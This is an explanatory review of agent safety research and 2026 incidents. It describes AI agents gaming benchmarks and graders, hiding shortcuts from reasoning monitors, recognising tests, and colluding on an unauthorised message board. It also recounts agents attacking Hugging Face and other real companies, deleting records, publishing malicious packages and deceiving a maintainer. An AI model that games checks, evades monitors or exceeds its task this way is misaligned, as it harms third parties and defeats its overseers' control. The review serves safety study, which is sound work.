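The target models had only 2 to 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, so they were much weaker than the agents training them. To test the approach on a stronger model, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result scored 65% on an audit of all ten failures. The released version of Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The 65%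 is probably inflated because the search optimised for that same audit, but achieving it took only about 2,400 training examples.

The automated researchers cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method in the hope of a luckier score. None of the confirmed cheating produced a method that the study reported. A more serious limit is that this approach only works on failures that someone has already noticed and learned to measure. Chen and colleagues also point out that some failures may only appear during days of agentic work. Each trial could then take a week, so an agent couldn't try hundreds of remedies in two days.

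### From refusing in text to refusing in action

A model that refuses a harmful request in conversation may still carry it out through tool calls, the commands an agent uses to operate other software. This finding comes from a study called *Mind the GAP*, cited in *Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026), a synthesis of 24 research papers and standards. The gap in Claude 4's training is one plausible reason, since a model that has learned to refuse only in conversations may not treat a tool call as the same kind of decision.

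Agents without extra protection did similarly poorly in other tests covered by the synthesis. Agent-SafetyBench tested 16 popular agents on 2,000 cases in 349 simulated environments, and none scored above 60% for safety. In WebGuard, a test of actions on websites, leading models without dedicated safeguards recognised fewer than 60% of the high-risk actions. These figures predate the current generation of models, which may well do better.

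Step-by-step checking is meant to close this gap. Each time the agent proposes a tool call, a separate program examines the call and the steps that led to it, then allows it, blocks it or sends it back for another try. The check has to happen before the call takes effect, because a review at the end of the task would be too late to stop files from being deleted. Koch and Wellbrock report that one such system, ToolSafe, reduced harmful tool calls by 65% on average. Another, ShieldAgent, caught 90.1% of the violations in its own benchmark.

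Either would be a worthwhile improvement for an agent that books meeting rooms. But even ShieldAgent's miss rate of about one in ten is thousands of times higher than the one in 36,500 that the worked example in the previous section required.

Catching more harmful actions usually means stopping more harmless ones too, and because harm is rare, false alarms can far outnumber correct ones. Suppose, as in that example, that agents carry out ten million tasks a day and 100 of them involve a harmful attempt. A checker that catches 90% of the attempts but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless tasks would produce 90 correct alarms and about 100,000 false ones every day, too many for any team of people to review. The company would have to either let the checker block actions without review and accept the lost work, or make it less sensitive and accept more misses. Judging whether a checker is usable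 at scale therefore requires its false-alarm rate as well as its catch rate.

Checkers that read an agent's written reasoning also miss any reasoning the agent doesn't write down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A checker that looks at the proposed action is less affected by this change, because the agent still has to issue the command, however little reasoning it has written.

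### Rules that software enforces

Some harmful actions can be recognised without any judgement. For example, an airline's agent should never cancel another customer's ticket, and a line of ordinary code can check that the name on the ticket matches the customer's before the cancellation goes through. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) calls such checks symbolic guardrails. A correctly written rule makes a bad action impossible by the route it checks, whereas a trained model or an AI checker only makes the action less likely.

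Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of agents and found only seven that stated requirements someone could verify from a record of the agent's actions. In 61% of the benchmarks, the agent received no safety requirements, and the designers expected it to share their idea of common sense. Another 24% gave only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without saying what that meant.

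The team then examined three sets of requirements in detail, for an airline's booking agent, a voice assistant in a car and an assistant for medical records. Software could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements (74%), nearly all with simple measures such as checking the details of a command or making the user press a confirmation button.

The 74% comes from three benchmarks, not all 80, and the share differed widely between them. In the airline and car benchmarks, which already had requirements, software could enforce 59 of 69 (86%). In the medical records benchmark, it could enforce 34 of 57 (60%). The original medical benchmark had no requirements, so an AI model wrote them, and the lower figure may partly reflect how the model phrased them. Medicine may also involve more judgement. The team left ten of the 34 unimplemented because they required medical knowledge it did not have, such as the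 right dosage units for each drug.

Hong and colleagues also ran the agents with and without enforcing the rules. The agent's instructions listed every requirement in all runs, so the comparison is between only telling a model the rules and also enforcing them.

| Agent and model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule when nothing enforced it | Tasks completed without enforcement | Tasks completed with enforcement |
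|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the rules in force, violations fell to zero in every case, but this was guaranteed because the study counted as violations only the actions that the rules would block. It is more informative that the agents completed at least as many tasks as before, because safeguards often make agents less useful and these apparently did not. The differences in task completion could be due to chance for the airline, but they were statistically significant for the car assistant and the medical records. A likely reason is that a blocked agent receives an error message explaining what was wrong and can try something else, whereas an unblocked agent finishes the task incorrectly.

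What can't such rules cover? Hong and colleagues found four kinds of requirement that resisted them:

- Manner: a medical assistant should stay neutral in tone.
- Truthfulness: an agent should not make up information.
- Procedure: a booking agent should ask for the customer's details before the details of the trip.
- Interpretation: an agent should offer compensation only if the customer explicitly asks for it, and software cannot easily tell what counts as asking.

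Developers can sometimes rewrite a requirement so that software can enforce it. For example, they could block compensation unless the customer's message is exactly the word "compensation". Software could enforce this rule every time, but the rule would deny compensation to nearly everyone with a legitimate claim.

The bigger limit is that every benchmark with agent-wide, verifiable rules tested an agent with a narrow job and a short list of tools. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents had such rules. A coding agent that can run any command on a computer has too many possible actions for anyone to list the bad ones in advance, and the time-horizon figures describe agents of this kind. For these agents, companies have to rely more on permissions and sandboxes.

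The share of requirements that software can enforce also doesn't measure how much harm it would prevent. If the most damaging mistakes in a hospital come from an assistant inventing test results, and software can't stop that, a company could enforce three-quarters of its requirements and still leave most of the danger in place. Estimating the miss rate for the whole system would require weighting each requirement by how often agents break it and how much damage results.

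### Instructions hidden in web pages and files

Prompt injection is hard to train against because an agent has to read text from strangers to be useful, but must refuse to obey some of it. It was one of the ten failures that Chen and colleagues studied. Their automated researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter model to resist it, and the trained model did better than the original on a hidden test that involved using tools. However, prompt injection was also one of the five cases in which the score for following instructions fell by about ten points. The training may have caused this drop, since a model that learns to ignore some instructions could easily start to ignore legitimate ones.

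Koch and Wellbrock report that ToolSafe, a step-by-step checking method, reduced harmful tool calls and helped agents under prompt-injection attack complete more of their legitimate tasks.

It is harder to say how much this protects against an attacker who keeps trying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent would act on 40% of hidden instructions without a safeguard, and that a safeguard cuts this by 65%, to 14%. An attacker who can make ten independent attempts would then succeed at least once 78% of the time, compared with 99% without the safeguard. The safeguard would therefore stop only about a fifth of the attackers who would otherwise succeed. Reports of a success rate for hidden instructions need to include how many tries the attacker had and whether the attacker could adjust to the defence between them.

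Repeated attempts are less effective against fixed rules. Software that blocks an agent from cancelling another customer's ticket will also block the thousandth attempt, whether it results from a hidden instruction or the agent's own mistake. Hong and colleagues tested a similar approach on 50 medical tasks in which a simulated user tried to manipulate the agent into breaking a requirement. Without enforcement, GPT-5 broke an enforceable rule in 62% of the runs. Enforcement stopped all of those violations, but it doesn't help if an attacker wants something the rules permit, such as a misleading summary of a patient's record.

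### Why the results are hard to compare

A developer could truthfully report very different failure rates for the same safeguard, depending on how it was tested. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, written instructions alone failed in 20% to 62% of runs, varying with the model, the agent's job and whether the users were manipulative. Tool design also mattered. When the medical agent composed its own web requests instead of choosing from eight purpose-built tools, the failure rate with ordinary users rose from 23% to 39%.

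Differences between benchmarks add to the problem. Koch and Wellbrock cite research showing that small choices in benchmark design can make agents look up to 100% better or worse, in relative terms, than they are. Most safeguards also come with a test chosen by their own inventors, as ShieldAgent does.

The evidence supports modest optimism about known failures. When researchers could measure a problem and put some effort into fixing it, they usually reduced it, and sometimes nearly eliminated it in tests. I would put less weight on any particular percentage, especially for agents stronger than those tested.

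These studies also don't show how well different kinds of safeguard work together. Kutasov and colleagues found that their training methods added to one another's effects, but this finding covers only training. An AI checker that caught 90% of a cruder model's mistakes might catch a much smaller share of a well-trained model's mistakes if those are all subtle. Testing this would require running the same agent on the same work with different combinations of safeguards, counting the failures that each combination misses, and repeating the tests against attackers who adapt.

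Few studies have tested safety methods in real use. Most results come from invented scenarios and simulated users, and models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Koch and Wellbrock, drawing on the paper *Proof-of-Guardrail*, also raise a more basic question about live systems, which is whether the safeguard a company advertises actually ran before the agent acted. Laboratory researchers know whether it ran because they switched it on themselves, but customers generally have to trust the company.

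## Why might test results not carry over to real use?

Developers test an agent to predict how it will behave once people rely on it. The prediction can fail because the test measured something other than that behaviour, because the model recognised the test, because training taught the model to produce whatever its grader scores highly, or because training removed a warning sign and left the behaviour it signalled in place. One test can have all four problems, but each works differently and needs a different remedy.

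### Asking a model what it would do

Many safety tests are questionnaires. The tester describes a situation in a few sentences, often with a list of possible actions, and asks the model what is right or what it would do. One item in TrustLLM, a widely cited collection of such tests, asks the model to imagine it is a babysitter and choose between exposing the child to something potentially lethal and keeping the child safe while following the parents' instructions. A model that picks the second option shows that it can identify the right answer, but few models would get this wrong.

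Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that such answers are poor evidence about agents. They borrow a standard from psychology called construct validity. A questionnaire about extraversion is useful only if the people who score highly also behave like extraverts. For a questionnaire to measure an agent's safety, the model's answers must match what it does once it has tools, and its behaviour must also be consistent across the situations it will meet. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concentrate on the first assumption, which they think researchers have neglected. They describe four differences between a model answering questions and an agent at work:

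- **Inputs.** A questionnaire might tell the model that a new version will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then ask whether it will. An agent in that position would see lunch plans, office chat, a fire safety policy and an email that mentions the update in passing. It would have to work out for itself that anything was at stake.
- **Outputs.** The model usually chooses from a short list. An agent builds long sequences of small commands, each of which may look harmless.
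- **Interaction.** The model answers once, whereas an agent acts, sees the result and adjusts.
- **Internal processing.** Scaffolding gives an agent memory and prompts it to plan, so the same model may reason differently.

The best evidence for their argument comes from studies that compare the same model in chat and as an agent. Two that they cite found, as *Mind the GAP* did, that a model can refuse a request in text but still carry it out. In a third, standard training on human feedback made a misaligned model behave well in chat but not in agentic tasks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the models in Anthropic's 2025 blackmail experiments had scored well on ordinary tests of safety and moral judgement.

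Some of the other evidence is weaker. Scaffolding raised one model's success rate on a number puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%. This shows that scaffolding changes what a model can do, but a model can get better at puzzles without becoming less honest. Models' sensitivity to wording is a more serious problem for questionnaires. Models often change their answer when someone rephrases a question without altering its meaning, and two conflicting answers can't both be correct predictions of what the model would do.

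Questionnaire answers may still be informative, because a questionnaire could understate every model's misbehaviour and still rank the models correctly. To find out, researchers would have to give many models the same questionnaires, run them all as agents and compare the results. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that the question is still open. The experiments by Kutasov and colleagues suggest some connection between conversation and action, since training a Claude model to give users good ethical advice also made it behave much better as an agent.

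A bad questionnaire score is therefore a reason to worry, but a good one is only weak evidence of how often an agent will attempt something harmful. Tests that put an agent in a simulated office with working tools, as Anthropic's honeypots do, avoid much of the problem, but not all of it, because customers build scaffolding that the developer has never seen. These simulations also give the model more opportunity to notice that the office is fake.

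### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. This recognition is a problem if it changes how the model behaves, and a tester usually can't tell whether it does.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, describes a test in which a machine was about to fill a prescription for warfarin, a blood thinner, at ten times the normal dose. No pharmacist was on duty. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 called this "a classic agentic safety test", considered what the "correct" behaviour would be, and decided to raise the alarm without intervening. It might do the same in a real hospital, but this test can't confirm that.

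Researchers detect evaluation awareness in several ways. They can search the model's answers and reasoning for remarks about being in a test, but this misses any awareness the model doesn't write down. They can ask the model afterwards how likely it was that the situation was artificial, although the question may prompt the suspicion. They can also use a probe, which checks whether the model's internal activity resembles the activity that test-like prompts produce. Anthropic also uses a tool that translates the model's internal activity into text, which another model then checks for signs of awareness.

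These methods give very different results. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They used AUROC to measure how well a probe separated test prompts from real users' messages. AUROC is the chance that the probe rates a random test prompt as more test-like than a random real message, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect separation 1. At the best layer of each model, the probe scored above 0.7. Yet when each model answered 1,000 questions from an honesty test three times, a judge found at least a weak sign of awareness of being tested in only 0.17% to 6.1% of the answers, depending on the model. The probe's score hardly predicted which answers these were.

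Real chats differ from test questions in subject, style and purpose, so the probe may have picked up some of those other differences too. Still, a low rate of remarks about testing is weak evidence that a model hasn't noticed it is being tested. Outsiders may not even be able to count the remarks. *Propensity Inference* (2026), a study of how features of a scenario affect models' behaviour, could analyse test awareness in only some models because for many others it had only summaries of their reasoning, or nothing.

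Leading models are better at recognising tests when researchers ask them to. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, on which nine frontier models recognised tests with an AUROC of up to 0.83 overall and up to 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work. Agentic tests, which best address the criticism of questionnaires, seem the easiest for models to recognise.

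To find out whether awareness of being tested changes behaviour, Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with it during an automated audit of Mythos 5. As a control, it also altered activity associated with irrelevant contrasts, such as a train arriving or leaving. Suppressing awareness led to "modest increases" in several kinds of misaligned behaviour, as it had with earlier models. The ordinary audit therefore made the model look somewhat better than it was. The true gap could be larger, because Anthropic can't be sure how much of the awareness it suppressed. Its three main measures of awareness agreed only weakly with one another.

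Awareness of being tested can also make behaviour worse. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) describes a reproduction of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face in which agents often concluded that they were in a test. One model, GLM 5.2, decided that the task had been built to measure its capabilities, which led it to attempt things outside the task's scope. During the real incident, OpenAI's agents had recognised a well-known test environment and still attacked a real company. According to the study, awareness was probably not the main cause of the behaviour in the reproduction. But the findings show that testers can't correct for awareness by assuming that every result makes an agent look safer than it is.

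Heidari and colleagues report that an outside organisation declined to give an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned that it might be in a test.

### Learning to satisfy the grader

In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually an automated one, assigns the rewards. Developers hope the model will learn to do what they intended the grader to reward. It may instead learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, which researchers call reward-seeking. Both tendencies produce the same behaviour when the grader rewards what the developer wants, so a model that behaves well in a test could have either.

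Running more tests of the same kind doesn't help, as the rule for updating on evidence makes clear:

*odds after the test = odds before × (chance of passing if the model follows its developer ÷ chance of passing if it follows the grader)*

If both kinds of model would pass, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change, however many tests the model passes. A useful test puts the model in a situation where the two explanations predict different behaviour.

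Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to create one. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader wants one thing and that users or the developer want the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies the same task and measured

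*reward-seeking gap = rate of a behaviour when the grader favours it − rate of that behaviour when the grader opposes it*

A model that follows the grader shows a large positive gap, and one that follows the other party shows a negative gap.

The method uses documents because telling a model in its instructions what the grader wants would look like a test, and the model might respond to that. The documents describe only what each party prefers, not how AI models behave, so the model has no example to imitate. They give the parties conflicting preferences because a model that learns only about the grader's preference may assume that users share it. In early experiments without that conflict, the method failed to identify which party a model was following.

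To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership, then tested whether the method could tell which was which. It worked for all three on short programming problems. On three other sets of tasks, it worked for two of the models, but the model trained to please the user came out as slightly favouring the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model, which is plausible, but a flaw in the measurement is hard to rule out.

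The researchers then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a capabilities training run that included no safety training. Most of the experiments used choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided with the grader more often. Their choices changed little when the conflict was between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, so they had not simply become more responsive to everyone's wishes.

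In another experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could finish the task only by breaking that promise.

| What the documents taught | If the model follows its developer | If the model follows the grader | Early o3 broke its promise | Late o3 broke its promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task; leadership wants honesty | Keeps its promise | Breaks its promise | 40% | 87% |
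| Grader rewards honesty; leadership wants the task finished | Breaks its promise | Keeps its promise | 24% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points in the early version to 78 in the late one. The top row shows that the late version's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. A tester who saw only the bottom row would have concluded that the late version was more honest than the early one. A second test, which tempted the models to falsify reports, showed a similar pattern. Researchers dispute why newer models behaved better in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, and the same kind of ambiguity affects their explanations.

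It is unclear how widely this applies. The o3 versions had no safety training, so they provide little direct evidence about the models that companies release. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of coding tasks, but results were mixed on the other two. There is also some evidence that reinforcement learning matters less for Gemini. In an informal update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team traced most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties to earlier stages of training, though it cautioned against extending this to other companies' models.

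Training on more varied tasks, the usual remedy for a model that has learned the wrong lesson, may not stop it from guessing what the grader will reward, because that strategy works well in almost any task. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), a mathematical framework for how traits spread during training, predicts that more variety with the same amount of computing favours this kind of strategy.

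Højmark and colleagues' method is the most direct way so far to separate the two explanations, but it requires a lot of training. The coding-style experiments alone needed 36 separately trained copies of each version of o3. The method also requires access to retrain the model, which for closed models only the developer or a partner it trusts would have.

### Removing the warning sign

When a model is about to cheat, its written reasoning often shows it. This makes the reasoning useful to developers, but it also tempts them to penalise any mention of cheating. If they do, the model can improve its score either by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it.

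A small Google training run shows the second outcome. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, explain that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which notes that the run was not part of any production model. Over the course of training:

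- Terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning.
- Features of its solutions that usually indicate cheating became 26% more frequent.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the second figure is a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silent, there would be 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled while a monitor that counted suspicious words showed a large improvement. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model referred to cheating about as often throughout, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop.

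Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Under this policy, a developer who finds a worrying pattern in the reasoning can't use the most obvious way to train it away. The policy also can't guarantee that the reasoning is a reliable sign to begin with. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better than any current model at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark for it did not yet exist.

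Developers could make the same mistake with evaluation awareness. Training a model to stop remarking on tests would reduce those remarks in its transcripts, but the model might recognise tests as often as before. In the Google run, Google could see the problem only because it examined the solutions as well as the reasoning, so developers should measure the behaviour separately from the warning sign.

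### Realistic tests and real use

Developers mainly answer these doubts by making tests more realistic, building them from records of real work, and pointing to what has happened since earlier models went into use. Anthropic does all three in the system card, where it says it remains fairly confident that it can test Mythos 5 for major alignment problems.

Making tests more realistic helps only up to a point. When Anthropic rewrote some of its training exercises to look more like real work, certain habits that seemed aimed at the grader became less common, such as showy remarks about the model's own good conduct, but internal signs that the model was thinking about a grader declined only modestly. Anthropic also had another model rate its audit scenarios for suspiciousness from 1 to 10, and awareness of being tested rose with the rating on every measure. Some scenarios will look like a test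 however carefully someone builds them, such as one in which an agent finds a note explaining how to undermine its own sandbox.

Even if a model suspects it is being tested, its behaviour could still be a fair guide to real use if it would also suspect a test when it met such a situation in reality. The test could be badly misleading if the model would take the real situation at face value. Anthropic says it can't yet tell which is true because it has no reliable source of real transcripts with comparably high stakes.

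Anthropic has built tests from records of its own staff working with Claude Code, its coding agent, by either continuing a session from some point or reconstructing it. These scenarios produced less awareness of being tested than invented ones. By the probes, they were about as hard to tell from real work as other real sessions were, but the other two measures still found markedly more awareness in them. The approach suits some of the threats that worry Anthropic most, such as a model tampering with its own safeguards or with its successor's training, because those would happen inside the company, where it has plenty of realistic material. It is less useful for testing work that agents have never done, or work for customers whose records the developer can't see.

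Public use avoids the problem of artificial scenarios. Anthropic reports that its earlier models have behaved in public use broadly as its tests led it to expect. It thinks a dramatic change is unlikely, though possible, between models as similar as Mythos 5 and its predecessor. It also found few internal signs that Mythos 5 was thinking about a grader during real work inside the company, which makes good behaviour there stronger evidence than good behaviour in an obvious test.

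This reply is the strongest of the three for common failures, because people would soon notice an agent that regularly deleted its users' files. It is much weaker for rare or hidden failures, because most real tasks give an agent little to gain from misbehaving, and a falsified result that nobody checks does not appear in the record. A record of public use also doesn't cover what agents do inside AI laboratories. And because developers release new models every few months, the models with the longest records are always ones that people are about to stop using.

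## What did the agent incidents of 2026 reveal about safeguards?

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI agents had attacked real companies or people during cybersecurity tests. The agents' assignment was to break into something, and the testers had switched off some of the safeguards in the public versions of these models. The incidents show what agents can do when the remaining safeguards fail and the targets are real, but they are much weaker evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use.

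### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI let three outside researchers work on its premises for six days to find out what its agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out on 26 August, the same week as OpenAI's own technical report. Hjalmar Wijk, like Cotra, works at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety research group.

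The agents were working on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Each had its own sandbox, but about 1,200 of them shared a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. Greenblatt (2026) says they used it to help each other cheat, and that within four hours they had a cheating method that worked across the whole benchmark. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the false results. The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, grew out of this effort, and about 700 agents joined it. According to METR (2026), the attack began on 11 July and wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. Hugging Face's forensics team reconstructed about 17,600 attack actions from its logs.

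With its usual safeguards off, OpenAI was relying mainly on isolation and alignment training. The isolation failed because of a previously unknown software flaw. The alignment training failed too. METR describes agents that recognised the attack was outside their assigned task and joined it anyway. Clearer instructions might not have stopped them, since they already knew the limits of their task.

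The message board also meant that the agents might not fail independently, which matters when estimating risk from the number of agents. One agent's discovery of a loophole could spread to hundreds of others within hours, so a test that ran each agent alone would have underestimated the damage they could do together.

Hugging Face's security alarms sounded in July, and OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own test agents were responsible. OpenAI's teams had seen agents taking unexpected actions and breaking out of test environments as early as May, according to Sabin (2026) in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem*. The outside investigators could not say much about these earlier warning signs because they concentrated on 7 to 13 July, the period that OpenAI had defined as the incident.

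Even that week produced too many records for the three investigators to read themselves. The agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and there were also 1,300 transcripts of the models' unedited reasoning. The investigators therefore relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the attack. Cotra told Sabin that they don't believe it deceived them but can't confirm this. The doubt is reasonable, because the agents under investigation had also researched how to tamper with their own transcripts.

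Greenblatt half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation". In a post reproduced by The Code, he judged that the team had worked out the overall story and had a pretty good aggregate picture of the agents' reasoning on some important questions, such as whether they knew their actions were undesired. He expects such investigations to get harder. The sequence of events is probably the most reliable finding, because Hugging Face had its own logs. The agents' intentions are less certain, because the evidence for them comes from the agents' own writing, which other AI models then summarised.

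### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company began the search on 23 July with 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and had found three incidents by the next day.

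The tests, built by an outside company called Irregular, were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to retrieve hidden information from a machine on a fictional network. The instructions set no limits on where Claude could look. They described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The table shows the outcome of each incident, including a fourth that Anthropic found in August.

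| Model | Outcome | Did the agent stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems | It had tried to abort its task but could not |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, took user data and deleted records | No, in any of four runs, although it recognised that the company was real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, and got into a security company's systems | No; it repeatedly stated that the internet was simulated |
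| Internal research model | Broke into a company's application | Yes, once it realised that the target was real |

Nobody noticed the incidents at the time. The earliest of the first three to be found happened in April, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not detected the activity. The fourth happened in January and went unnoticed for about seven months. The first search missed it because it mistakenly left out a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found those transcripts while assembling material for METR.

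Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic reports that this search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but it again depends on an AI model's reading of the records, and Claude never reviewed the 98% of transcripts that the scan did not flag.

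Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause of the incidents. In July, it thought they were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software around the model.) Claude had said in its reasoning that the targets were simulated, and Anthropic accepted this as what Claude believed. By September, Anthropic thought it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. It now blamed the models' recklessness and their biased reasoning, which favoured whatever conclusion let the task continue.

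The new diagnosis rests partly on experiments in which researchers returned to a point in a transcript, changed the evidence in front of the model and ran it again. Clearer evidence that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Researchers also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence from the run, without giving them the task. They were much more likely to conclude that the system was real, so a lack of ability doesn't explain the mistake.

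The same method undercut the most hopeful finding in the July account. Anthropic had noted with cautious optimism that its newest model, the internal research model, was the one that stopped attacking. When researchers reran that model from points in the same transcript, it usually kept attacking. The good outcome may have been luck, which is hard to detect in a single run.

Anthropic tested whether its other safeguards would have caught the first three incidents:

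- The filters on Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, would have blocked all three.
- The checks that block dangerous actions in Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked two.
- New monitors that can stop an agent as it works caught the behaviour reliably.
- New monitors that review an agent's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because its reasoning persuaded them that the environment was simulated.

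The last result is the most important for the design of safeguards, because biased reasoning can cause a harmful action and also hide it from a monitor that trusts the reasoning. A developer therefore can't treat alignment training and this kind of monitoring as independent layers. The other results are encouraging, but replaying an old transcript can't show what an agent would have done after the first block. These agents had already worked for 10 to 34 hours, so they might well have tried something else.

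Anthropic's pre-release tests had not detected misalignment this severe. TechSpot quotes the company as admitting that it "had been largely relying on a single layer of defense" when it needed several. On 1 September, in the system card for its next model, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment causing catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

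### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The third episode happened at UK AISI, a government body that tests frontier models. Its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve cybersecurity challenges on simulated networks. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

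In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and to deceive its maintainer into approving the change. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence that the agents had caused real-world harm. It also said that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases, and that this depended on people's vigilance rather than on a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

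Unlike Anthropic, the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, so that the test would reflect what a human attacker could do. It had also switched off the developers' cyber filters. It had not told the agents not to use the internet against outsiders, because it thought models with alignment training didn't need that instruction. The isolation around the institute's internal systems did not fail, and no agent tried to break out of it.

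The institute's general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The institute detected the problem much faster than Anthropic did, but it had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked. Such monitoring could have blocked the actions sooner.

Some of the challenges also contained mistakes. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) explains that the instructions for some runs prohibited the route that the intended solution required. Mythos 5 tried the prohibited route in seven of ten such runs. An impossible task probably makes an agent more likely to break the rules, but it doesn't fully explain the behavior, because agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs that they could have completed as intended.

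The episode also makes Anthropic's own incidents less reassuring, because it shows that a handful of cases can't rule out a kind of bad behaviour. In September, Anthropic emphasised that Claude had never tried to conceal evidence or coordinate with other agents in its four incidents. But in the institute's test, Mythos 5 tried to make its earlier activity look harmless when someone challenged it, and one agent left accounts and other material that later agents found and used.

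### Did later models improve, or recognise the test?

On 23 October, Anthropic and the institute each published an analysis of the episode. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) and the institute's report agree on the basic facts, and both organisations found that newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in simulations of such tests. They disagree about how much training contributed. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have helped, while the institute can't rule out that the newer models were careful because they recognised that they were being evaluated.

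The institute's evidence comes from *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, in which Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) had eight models attempt cybersecurity challenges in 100 simulated scenarios. They measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party. When a model held back, they read its reasoning to see why.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
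|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

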